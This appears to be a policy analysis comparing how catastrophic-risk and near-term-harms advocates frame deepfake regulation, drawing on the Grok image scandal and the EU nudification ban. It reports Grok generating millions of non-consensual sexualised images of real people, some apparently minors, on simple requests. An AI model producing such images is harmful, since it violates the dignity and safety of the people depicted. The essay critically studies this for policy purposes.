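On sexual content, Miotti and Wasil cite Home Security Heroes, which Euronews (2023) describes as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud. Its analysts counted 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023 and reported a 550% increase since 2019. FactCheckNI, a fact-checking service in Northern Ireland, found that the 2019 count of 14,678 came from a different company, now called Sensity, which used a similar method.

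The "over 400%" figure may come from a 464% increase in pornographic deepfake videos that is also cited. EA Business Times' *Deepfake Crisis Surges With $12.3B in Fraud Losses* dates that increase from 2022 to 2023, but *Deepfake Liability*, by Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, dates it from 2019. Even the campaigners were inconsistent. PR Newswire's *More Than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024), a press release for a letter that ControlAI helped promote, reports a 400% rise in deepfake creation from 2019 to 2023.

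An independent researcher's count, which WIRED published and HITB (2023) excerpted, suggests slower growth. People uploaded 73,000 videos to 35 deepfake pornography sites in 2022 and 113,000 in the first nine months of 2023. At that pace the total for 2023 would have been about 150,000, roughly double the year before. That is still very fast, and the count leaves out still images, such as the one in the colleague example, so the campaign had a good case without the larger number.

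### An open letter and a coalition

On 21 February 2024, three weeks after ControlAI's statement, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors published an open letter with the same title. They made three demands:

- Governments should fully criminalise deepfake child pornography, even when the children are fictional.
- Anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or helps them spread should face criminal penalties.
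- Software developers and distributors should have to prevent their audio and visual products from creating harmful deepfakes, and should be liable if users can get round the preventive measures too easily.

These demands are narrower than ControlAI's proposal. They apply to people who act "knowingly" and to fakes that are "harmful", and they do not mention companies that rent out computing power. The letter also encourages manufacturers and media companies to put tamper-proof digital seals on authentic recordings. A seal identifies the real recording, so unlike a watermark, it does not depend on forgers to label their fakes.

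Both catastrophic-risk advocates and near-term harms advocates signed the open letter urging deepfake regulation. Insurance Journal's *‘AI Godfather’, Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter* names Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* adds the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter had more than 300 signatures when it was released and later reached at least 1,655.

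The signatories gave different reasons. Critch called deepfakes "a huge threat to human society". Buolamwini told Verdict that people need biometric rights, meaning rights over their own face, voice and body, because it is so easy to take and transform someone's likeness. Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, wanted lawmakers to hold platforms to account for child sexual abuse material. A right over one's face would be worth having even if AI never became more capable, so Buolamwini could sign without sharing anyone's fears about superintelligence.

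The Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement, helped to prepare or promote the letter. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI promoted it by email through a parallel coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. The Future of Life Institute says in *Protecting Against Deepfakes* that it launched the campaign in February 2024 with ControlAI as a supporter, while ControlAI says that it "spearheaded" the coalition. Both agree that most members came from other fields, and ControlAI describes them as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". Members included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now and the student group Encode Justice.

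The institute used the coalition to press for developer liability. It compared the deepfake bills before the US Congress and recommended amendments to make model developers liable, which it considered the way to address the "core cause of the problem". For Europe, it proposed using corporate criminal liability under the EU directive on violence against women. In *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*, written for the institute, Cumming (2024) reports that the singer Annie Lennox joined in August 2024 and asked lawmakers to hold to account the technology companies "whose AI models enable this harm". Cumming also cites a figure of 75% of Americans supporting developer liability when people use image models for harm, which is better evidence for the institute's policy than a poll on banning deepfakes in general. In October the Future of Life Institute (2024)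 again publicised the coalition's demand that US lawmakers make both developers and deployers liable.

### A precedent for regulating developers

Miotti and Wasil link the campaign to catastrophe mainly at the end of their paper. They describe deepfakes as one of the first clear cases of rapid AI progress threatening both individuals and society. They recommend a wide range of further policies and refer the reader to two of their own 2023 papers, one on extinction risks and the other on a treaty to cap the computing power used for advanced AI. They add that a deepfake law would give policymakers a chance to put guardrails and processes in place against later threats.

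The advocates do not explain how regulating deepfakes would help to control a superintelligence, but the legal methods are similar. Requiring a developer to show that its image model resists misuse is much like requiring one to show that a very capable model will not use forbidden abilities, which ControlAI demands in its later plan. Customer checks by cloud companies could also serve both purposes, and Miotti and Wasil cite an earlier proposal for such checks that was about frontier AI. Once a legislature has accepted that AI developers have a duty before anyone is hurt, it may find it easier to extend that duty to other AI risks than to create a new one.

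But the precedent covers only part of what ControlAI now wants. Miotti and Wasil would punish negligence, so a developer that took reasonable precautions could carry on. ControlAI's plan for superintelligence would prohibit development however careful the developer was. On Shavell's reasoning, liability would also do very little to prevent a disaster that bankrupted the company or left nobody to sue it. The checks and demonstrations required in advance would transfer to superintelligence much better than the lawsuits would. Even so, nobody can safely test for loss of control the way a tester can check an image model by asking it for a nude picture of a real person.

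### Evidence that companies release systems too freely

Bengio has drawn a different lesson from deepfakes, that the AI industry is "too unconstrained". He made this criticism in January 2026, after Grok, the AI tool of Elon Musk's company xAI, had let users generate non-consensual sexualised images of real people. According to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory's (2026) summary of his comments to the Guardian, he argued that companies are deploying powerful systems without the guardrails society needs, and that this is visibly harming individuals and the public sphere.

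The comment is relevant to catastrophe because of what it suggests about the companies, and it does not depend on any prediction about superintelligence. Sexual images of real people are about the most foreseeable misuse of an image generator, and a company can test for them before release. If commercial pressure leads a company to neglect even that, there is less reason to trust it with a danger that is harder to see and more expensive to prevent. Bengio (2026) makes the connection more directly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an October appeal to AI researchers. He writes that leading models produce new and worse harms week after week, and that researchers predicted most of them years or even decades ago.

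The Grok episode is evidence about a company's willingness to take care, but much weaker evidence about whether care would be enough to prevent a loss of control. A company can decide to block sexual images of real people, and even an imperfect filter would stop many of them, whereas preventing a loss of control may require knowledge that nobody has. The episode also involves only one company, and others may behave better. Still, a regulator has to judge willingness somehow, and a company's past releases are a better guide than its promises.

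### Deepfakes and the wider danger of persuasion

*Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), the letter by Critch and others, suggests a third connection. It opens with experts' warnings that AI could do significant harm to humanity, then adds that AI's ability to imitate real people greatly increases its impact. In a 2026 podcast summarised by the Mexican university UDLAP, Bengio similarly warned that people could misuse AI to undermine democracy through personalised persuasion. On this view, deepfakes are one of several ways to manipulate people, and a society that AI can manipulate may be unable to govern AI.

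There is now good experimental evidence that AI can persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) first found that AI changed attitudes more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

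A further experiment measured behaviour through how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to charity. AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues specified this comparison before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance result. The canvassers were also a demanding standard because they raise money for a living.

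However, the experiments used written conversation, with no fake faces or voices and no impersonation of a real person. They do not show whether a deepfake persuades people better than a genuine recording, or how long viewers believe one. The canvassers all came from one firm, and typing may have kept them from using skills they would use in person. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller decision than changing one's vote.

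If anything, the results weaken the case for treating deepfakes as the main persuasion problem. ControlAI's definition covers voices, images and videos but not text. Its proposed ban would therefore allow a chatbot to persuade a million people in individual text conversations, as long as it didn't impersonate anyone. Someone who mainly fears mass manipulation would need a different law, perhaps one on how companies may deploy persuasive systems.

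The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that Bengio chairs, also keeps these subjects apart. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it places synthetic content under malicious use, in a section on criminal activity that covers fraud, blackmail, intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Influence and manipulation has a separate heading under malicious use, and ASIS International notes that the category also includes biological and chemical risks and cyberattacks. A system that escaped human control would fit better under malfunctions.

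So the report covers deepfakes alongside potential catastrophes, but treats them as a harm in their own right, not as an early stage of something worse. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a secondary summary, adds that individual cases of AI-enabled crime are well established, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. This lack of data is another reason to be cautious about the campaign's growth figures. The summary also says that the use of AI in real influence operations is documented but not yet widespread.

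### Are deepfakes a means to another end?

A sceptic could conclude from this history that organisations worried about extinction used a popular cause to win rules they wanted for other reasons. Some facts fit that view. Miotti and Wasil had published both of their papers on catastrophic risk before the deepfake campaign began. The campaign stopped after about seven months, although people went on making deepfakes. Its proposals concentrate on developers and computing power, where ControlAI has other interests, and include no new procedure for getting a picture taken down quickly, which a victim might want most.

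Other facts weaken the objection that Miotti and Wasil were hiding a wider agenda. They stated the wider purpose in their conclusion and cited the extinction paper by name. They praised the UK's Online Safety Act for its duties on social media companies and presented their plan as an addition to it, which partly explains why they gave removal so little attention. They also proposed criminal penalties for creators and a right to sue, neither of which would do much about superintelligence. A law can serve two purposes, and a woman benefits if it prevents a deepfake of her, whichever purpose Miotti and Wasil cared about more. The objection would be serious if the second purpose had made the law worse for victims, for instance by directing political effort toward regulating cloud companies instead of speeding up removal.

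ControlAI's later change of subject does not settle the question of motive. Its list of campaigns shows that it was already working on general-purpose AI in November 2023, when it opposed exempting foundation models (large models on which many products depend) from the EU's AI Act. The deepfake campaign followed, and in March 2025 the organisation began the Direct Institutional Plan against superintelligence. It says it started the new campaign because of the race between AI companies and the danger that humanity would lose control if superintelligence came in the next few years. Its page on the deepfake campaign gives an end date but no reason for ending it.

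Some catastrophic-risk advocates would not have run the campaign, because they regard most present harms as a distraction from the core problem. In their experience, people who hear about superintelligence, including some who work at AI companies, often picture a better chatbot. These advocates want listeners to imagine a system that could do science by itself and outmanoeuvre its opponents, and they think talk of fake pictures draws attention back to existing products. They favour drastic measures, such as an international pause negotiated with China, which they believe politicians will accept only if they understand why such measures are needed. On this view, a large coalition against deepfakes would be pursuing the wrong goal. Other advocates disagree and see public anger about many kinds of AI harm as added support for policies that both groups want.

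The disagreement depends partly on whether support for one campaign carries over to the other. If it does, many of the 64 legislators who backed the deepfake ban should also be among the more than 110 UK lawmakers ControlAI now counts in its coalition on superintelligence. Even a large overlap would be weak evidence, because the same politicians might just be interested in technology. ControlAI now appears closer to the stricter view. It declines to support policies that do not address extinction risk, and its deepfake bill would meet that standard only if the argument from precedent is sound.

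## How do near-term harms advocates frame deepfakes?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and AlgorithmWatch consider harm to the people depicted sufficient reason for a law against deepfakes. Near-term harms advocates describe the harm of deepfakes in four ways: as violence against women, as child abuse, as the output of an unsafe product, and as damage to evidence and public trust. The description they choose affects whom they blame and what they ask lawmakers to do. In December 2025 and January 2026, a single AI tool gave them examples of all four.

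### What Grok allowed

The tool was Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, which also owns the social network X. Anyone who saw a photograph on X could reply to it, mention Grok's account and ask for an altered version with a request as simple as "put her in a bikini." The account then posted the result publicly in the same conversation.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the account. About 95% were replies, almost all from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images. One company was the developer, the app maker and the platform here, whereas these could be three different businesses in the example of the man who wants a nude picture of his colleague.

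xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, according to AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Just before Christmas, a button appeared that let users edit any image on X, as Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, found that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many.

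Musk first responded by blaming users. On 3 January he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ) X limited image generation to paying users. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards, so AI Forensics accuses X of having "monetized the restriction". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that in mid-January X announced that the Grok account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. By AI Forensics' count, the share of images with people in minimal clothing had by then fallen from about half to below 10%.

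Those limits applied to Grok's account on X, but its own app and website kept producing sexual images in private. Reuters found that the chatbot still sexualised pictures of people even when told that those people did not consent. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that by October 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped UK users of the standalone service from viewing, generating or sharing pornography.

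### How many images, and of whom?

The best-known figure is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok posted three million sexualised images in 11 days. Researchers used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results.

| Analysis | Window | Images examined | Result | Margin of error |
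|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, with no filter for content, classified by an AI model; 100 checked by hand | 53% showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger | None stated |
| Conger and colleagues, for the New York Times | Sample from 1 to 7 January, applied to 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, classified by two AI models; a selection checked by hand | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women | None stated |
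| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in The Decoder | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000, classified with AI | 65%, or about 3.0 million, were sexualised; about 23,300 probably showed children | About ±0.7 percentage points, calculated here from the sample size |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the analysts counted different things. The newspaper counted only women and aimed for a cautious minimum, while the Center also counted men and children. The Center's definition covered sexual poses, sexual fluids and anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not examine the prompts. Its total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok invented from a text description, and does not show how many images were non-consensual.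 OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, still calls all three million non-consensual.

The margin in the last row uses the standard formula for a random sample, with p for the share found and n for the sample size:

**margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)**

For sexualised images in general, p is 0.65 and n is 20,000, which gives a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points, or about 31,000 images either way. The figure for children is much less certain because it rests on only 101 images, and the formula gives a range of roughly 18,800 to 27,900. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for any mistakes the AI tool made about a person's age or clothing.

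These mistakes could matter more than the sampling. Bouchaud manually reviewed the roughly 400 images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. They made up 0.15% of the full sample, compared with 0.5% of the Center's. The two studies' periods overlap by only four days and their definitions differ, so neither result refutes the other, but "23,000" is clearly not a minimum. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats it as a minimum and describes all the images as child sexual abuse material, although a definition that includes swimwear will cover some legal images.

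The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is similar in scale to the newspaper's total, which averages about 8,300 an hour, and the Center's, which averages about 11,400. The detection company Copyleaks found only about one a minute on 31 December, Indicator reports, but it was trying to count just the non-consensual images and called its estimate conservative.

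These figures all count images. One woman may appear in hundreds of them, so there could be far fewer victims than images. The closest figure to a count of people comes from an older site, Mr. Deepfakes. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, about eleven each, according to researchers whom Conger and colleagues cite. Measuring how many people have been victims would take a survey, and the result would depend heavily on the question. Asking people whether anyone has made a sexual fake of them misses victims who never found out, and asking whether they know a victim can count the same person several times.

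Campaign documents about deepfakes often rely on figures that measure something else. A brief from AI Forensics cites a UNESCO estimate that 58% of women have experienced technology-facilitated gender-based violence, a category much wider than deepfakes. It also claims that deepfakes have risen 550% since 2019 and that 99% target women and girls. Both figures come from Home Security Heroes' 2023 count of videos, which was more than two years old when the brief appeared.

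### A picture she did not agree to

In the first frame, deepfakes are wrong because the person depicted did not consent. AI Forensics argues that making a sexualised or humiliating image of someone without her consent violates her autonomy and dignity, and that "the harm is real regardless of whether the image is 'fake'". The brief treats this as part of violence against women. In Bouchaud's sample, about 81% of the people shown in minimal clothing appeared to be women, and most of the users who requested images appeared to be men, among those whose face or first name gave any clue.

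The group objects to laws that cover only "sexually explicit" pictures, because a fake bikini picture can humiliate a woman who would never have posed for one. It also gives the example of an image altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which many viewers would not consider sexual but which exposes her against her will. ControlAI's short definition of a deepfake depended on whether a reasonable person would mistake the image for real, while the consent frame applies whether or not anyone believes the image.

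The first person responsible is the user who asks for the image. AI Forensics wants governments to criminalise making such images, even if nobody distributes them. The man in the colleague example would then be guilty even if he kept the only copy on his phone. AI Forensics also wants the company that supplies the model and the platform that embeds it to share responsibility, and it complains that victims have no clear route to compensation.

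Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch also describes the images as violence. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, says that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it, and asks the European Commission to do more. When an EU ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also called non-consensual deepfake nudes "a form of gender-based violence" and said that removing them after the harm was not nearly enough, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

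A criminal law based on consent alone would cover too much. It would apply to a cartoonist who alters a photograph of a minister without asking, and few people would want to prosecute that. Lawmakers therefore have to require that the content also be sexual, intimate or degrading, and they must still decide whether that includes an image that puts a woman in a bikini or removes her hijab. Digital-rights groups have a related worry that platforms required to remove pictures quickly will take down lawful speech.

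### Children's rights

Arguments against deepfakes of children do not depend on consent, because a child cannot give it. The 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online, bases its case on the duties that governments accepted under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. In July 2026 it coordinated a joint statement for a United Nations meeting. The statement, *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), lists deepfake nudes of children and AI-generated child sexual abuse material among the threats to children's safety and dignity.

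Its signatories want the companies that "build, deploy, and profit from" AI to be responsible for managing the risks, rather than parents and children. The Grok episode gives some support to that view, because careful behaviour offered little protection. Bouchaud found cases in which teenage girls had posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as making them appear as a ballerina. Male users replied asking for sexualised versions, and Grok produced them. Some other images showed children who looked younger than five. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse material, reported that people had also used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

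The signatories want governments to ban AI systems used to generate child sexual abuse material, to stop companies from training models on children's images without consent and strict necessity, and to require prompt and effective remedies for children and their families. In one badly drafted passage, they call for a ban on both manipulative chatbots and systems that generate abuse material "unless and until" companies can show that they respect children's rights and safety. That exception makes sense for a chatbot, but the signatories can hardly have intended it for a system that produces child abuse imagery.

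Removal is a weak remedy. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after a post was gone, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

### A product that worked as designed

A third view is that the fault lies in the business decision to release the tool. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's petition *AI platforms must stop harming people* claims that the necessary safeguards already exist but that too many companies are "choosing speed and profit over safety". The center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the New York Times that earlier nudifying tools had lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform.

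AI Forensics uses this to argue for legal duties. Users did not have to trick the system, so xAI cannot claim the misuse was unforeseeable. The chatbot had live access to current events and public figures, which made targeted harassment easier. Each picture was one click away from more than 500 million users. The model and the platform had the same owner, so no outside supplier was involved. Under xAI's terms of service, however, users own the output and are responsible for it.

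Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance with EU law, adds evidence that xAI and X paid little attention to safety. Grok reportedly had two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025, while one estimate put its monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of the year. X had to assess the risks of its service every year, but it did not assess Grok in any of its three reports. In one report, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the company removed the guardrails, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value.

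The evidence about motive is circumstantial. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. A comparison by the deepfake expert Henry Ajder is more telling. He says in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* that Grok still falls short of other mainstream tools, which supports the charge that xAI could have done better. But xAI's competitors also want users and revenue, so if they behaved better, commercial pressure alone can't explain what happened.

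Advocates of this frame want companies to test products before release and to pay for the harm if they don't. They also appeal to other businesses with power over the product. For example, twenty-eight women's groups and other progressive non-profits wrote to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried X and Grok. Both companies' policies prohibit such apps, and both had removed similar ones from other developers, but Engadget found Grok still available in late January.

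Ofcom, the UK regulator, is conducting a narrower investigation into X's procedures as a platform. It has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X handled the reports, according to its update of 14 October 2026, *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not yet decided whether X broke the law. Even a finding against X on these procedures might leave open whether anyone should have released the image tool at all.

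### Evidence and public trust

The fourth frame is harm to people who aren't depicted in the deepfake. If anyone can produce a convincing image of a politician, voters may believe things that never happened, and politicians can dismiss real recordings as fake. Courts, journalists and human rights investigators depend on recordings, so the damage could spread well beyond any one victim.

Bouchaud found that 6% of the images in the AI Forensics sample showed recognisable public figures. There were more than 350 such figures, about a third of them political, including Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Ursula von der Leyen. Grok also produced Nazi symbols and Islamic State group propaganda in response to undisguised requests, such as one to replace one flag with the other. Bouchaud saw no sign of a safeguard against material usable as propaganda or disinformation.

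Near-term harms advocates hold the model's provider responsible for failing to filter requests, and the platform responsible for spreading the deepfakes. In its statement, the 5Rights Foundation blames recommendation systems that reward content for attracting attention, whether or not it is accurate. Advocates usually propose labels, watermarks and records of origin as remedies.

But the Grok images are weak evidence for this frame. Most appeared under the chatbot's own name, directly below a request to create them, so viewers had little reason to take them for photographs, and a label would have added almost nothing. The danger to public trust begins when somebody reposts an image elsewhere without that context, and none of the Grok counts measured how often that happened.

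### Allies with different values

Supporters of these frames often make the same demand, which can hide how little else they agree on. For example, the UK restriction on Grok's standalone service blocks pornography whether or not the person shown consented to it. A religious conservative who considers pornography wrong in itself would welcome this even if every image showed an invented adult. A feminist group focused on consent might see nothing wrong with some of the blocked images, and would notice that a bikini picture of a real woman may not count as pornography.

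Children's organisations have their own priorities. Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, criticises Grok in its product review *Grok and @grok on X* for not identifying teenage users and therefore exposing them to adult content and companions designed for erotic role play. Age checks would address that complaint, but they require users to give up some privacy and would not help an adult woman whose photograph another adult has altered.

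Calls to monitor AI use can also conflict with calls for privacy. AI Forensics wants every provider of general-purpose AI models to monitor how people use them and report abuse. The digital-rights groups Derechos Digitales and Data Privacy Brasil signed the 5Rights-led statement, which asks governments to end unlawful digital surveillance. The two demands are compatible if a law limits what providers may record, but the groups would probably disagree about where to set those limits.

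Researchers on racial justice focus on who is depicted in deepfakes. Joy Buolamwini's demand for rights over one's own face grew out of work on biased AI, and from that perspective it matters that some of the abuse was racist or antisemitic as well as sexual. Indicator describes a request to put a swastika bikini on a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. A law that covers only nudity would miss most of what was wrong with that image. Remedies can also treat people unequally, so if a platform uses face recognition to find copies of a victim's picture, the system has to work equally well on every victim's face.

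### Does this approach always come too late?

A catastrophic-risk advocate could accept all four frames but object that they only address harm that has already happened. The EU's slow response supports this objection. An app for undressing women first appeared around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, but the EU's ban on such tools took effect in December 2026, almost a year after the Grok episode. If legislators need seven years to deal with a harm that almost nobody defends, they will be much too slow to deal with one that leaves no time to respond.

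The 5Rights-led statement contains the strongest reply. More than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International and Save the Children, supported it at its release, and the total later passed 120. They want companies to show that any AI system affecting children is safe and respects their rights before it reaches the market, which they call "precertification". Companies would have to assess the effects on children's rights beforehand. Where there is a risk of harm, governments and companies would have to follow the precautionary principle and protect children without waiting for full proof. Like ControlAI's licensing plan, precertification puts the burden of proof on the developer.

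Precertification would very probably have caught Grok's image editing, since a tester needed only a photograph of a clothed person and a short request. The long delay in dealing with such tools came more from weak legal duties and slow enforcement than from a failure to foresee the harm.

The rule would still need careful drafting. X left Grok out of its risk reports, and a company could similarly claim that a general image editor does not "affect children", although anyone can upload a child's photograph to it. Companies would also have to repeat the assessment whenever they added a significant capability, since a certificate from Grok's original launch would not have covered the editing button, which was added later. Repeated assessments would be expensive for products that change every few weeks. The statement calls for independent proof of safety but does not specify who would provide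 it.

The effect of precertification on a harm that nobody has yet suffered is harder to predict, because testers look for things they know about. The statement sometimes goes beyond settled evidence, for example in its warnings that companion chatbots may affect how children form their identity. But all the risks on its list concern effects that researchers have at least begun to observe, and the list does not include loss of control over AI. Read literally, the precautionary principle would apply to a system capable of killing everyone, since such a system would affect children. But a child-rights assessment is unlikely to discover such a system, and the people conducting it would need quite different skills to do so.

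The statement's proposal would still change incentives, because a company could not earn money from a product until it had passed. Baroness Kidron, the honorary president of 5Rights Foundation, had earlier complained in its *Children are not test subjects* of untested systems "rushed to market". Governments have so far responded by promising to cooperate. On 10 July 2026, France, Spain and Kenya launched a coalition of 18 states to seek safe and rights-respecting AI for children, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026). A state's membership does not oblige any company to test a product, so precertification still depends on each country passing a law.

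## Whose reasoning do current laws follow?

The European Union already has a narrow version of what the 5Rights-led statement asks for, covering one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not supply an AI system in the EU that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Lawmakers justified the ban as a way to prevent violence against women and children. The EU, California and New York also have laws about large-scale danger from the most capable models, but those laws bind different companies for different reasons. The United Kingdom has laws on intimate images but none on frontier models.

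### The EU's ban on nudification tools

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban in July to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 lists the practices that are illegal outright. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. Consent is irrelevant under point (bb), and the few exceptions are for purposes such as police work and testing whether a system complies.

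A nudification app is illegal because its purpose is to produce sexualised deepfakes. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban also covers general image generators and chatbots. The supplier of a general tool breaks the law if prohibited images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get them without significant technical changes, and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

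Lawmakers gave examples of safeguards in the regulation's preamble. A developer can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and outputs, look for signs of abuse and let people report it. These measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The supplier must also correct misuse that it sees or that others report. The standard does not require perfect prevention, and Köver notes that users can get round the filters that OpenAI and Google already run. The law sets no threshold for how many successful attempts are too many, so a regulator will have to decide.

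The ban mostly does not cover the request that made Grok notorious, which was to put a woman in a bikini. It defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and lawmakers expressly left out realistic partial nudity that does not reveal them. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, mentions fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini among the images that caused the outrage. A tool that made only such pictures would probably remain legal, and so would one that removed a Muslim woman's hijab. AI Forensics had objected to this kind of limit, but lawmakers accepted it to protect free expression and wrote in the preamble that the prohibitions are "closely tailored".

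The man who wants a nude picture of his colleague would probably not break this law either. The ban mainly targets the app maker, and its prohibition on use binds only "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude anyone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law has to deal with him. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise making sexual fakes and then publishing them, but it does not require them to punish a man who makes one and keeps it to himself.

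If the app maker built its product on an open-weight model, responsibility is harder to assign. AlgorithmWatch supported the ban. In its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) call the images gender-based violence with a "silencing effect" on women's participation in democracy, but they also wanted careful drafting to spare legitimate uses. According to Köver, AlgorithmWatch warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. Under the new rules, someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model becomes the supplier of a new system and is responsible for it. That is fair to the original developer, but it helps the victim only if a regulator can find the person who removed the safeguards.

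### How lawmakers justified going upstream

In the preamble, the European Union's legislators describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, "in particular" against women, and say it harms dignity, autonomy and private life. They describe synthetic child abuse material as a threat that normalises sexual violence against children. This reasoning is almost the same as that of the consent and children's rights frames.

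Politicians used the same language, and the statements cited here do not appeal to extinction or loss of control. In the European Commission's press release of 2 December, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen spoke first of gender-based violence, then said that the AI Act "bans tools behind this abuse". *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the file. He spoke of a schoolgirl, a colleague, a mother and a daughter, and said that victims had been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image, but "now we are stopping it at source". *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, urged member states in October to enforce the ban and called violence against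 women, online or offline, "intolerable and deplorable".

Dutch authorities also made a practical argument for a European ban. They said that existing law mainly let them act against individual offenders, whereas a ban would reach the root of the problem (ACM, *Dutch regulators, the Dutch Police, and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service welcome*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, gave a similar reason for wanting a ban. He thought the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the platforms, so "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it", according to Entrevue (2026).

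Support for upstream duties can come from concern about catastrophic risk or about harm to individuals, so it is not a reliable sign of catastrophic-risk thinking. ControlAI wants these duties because a disaster would leave no second chance. Dutch police officers and Green politicians wanted one because offenders are numerous and hard to catch, and because the harm to a woman whose image has spread is also irreversible.

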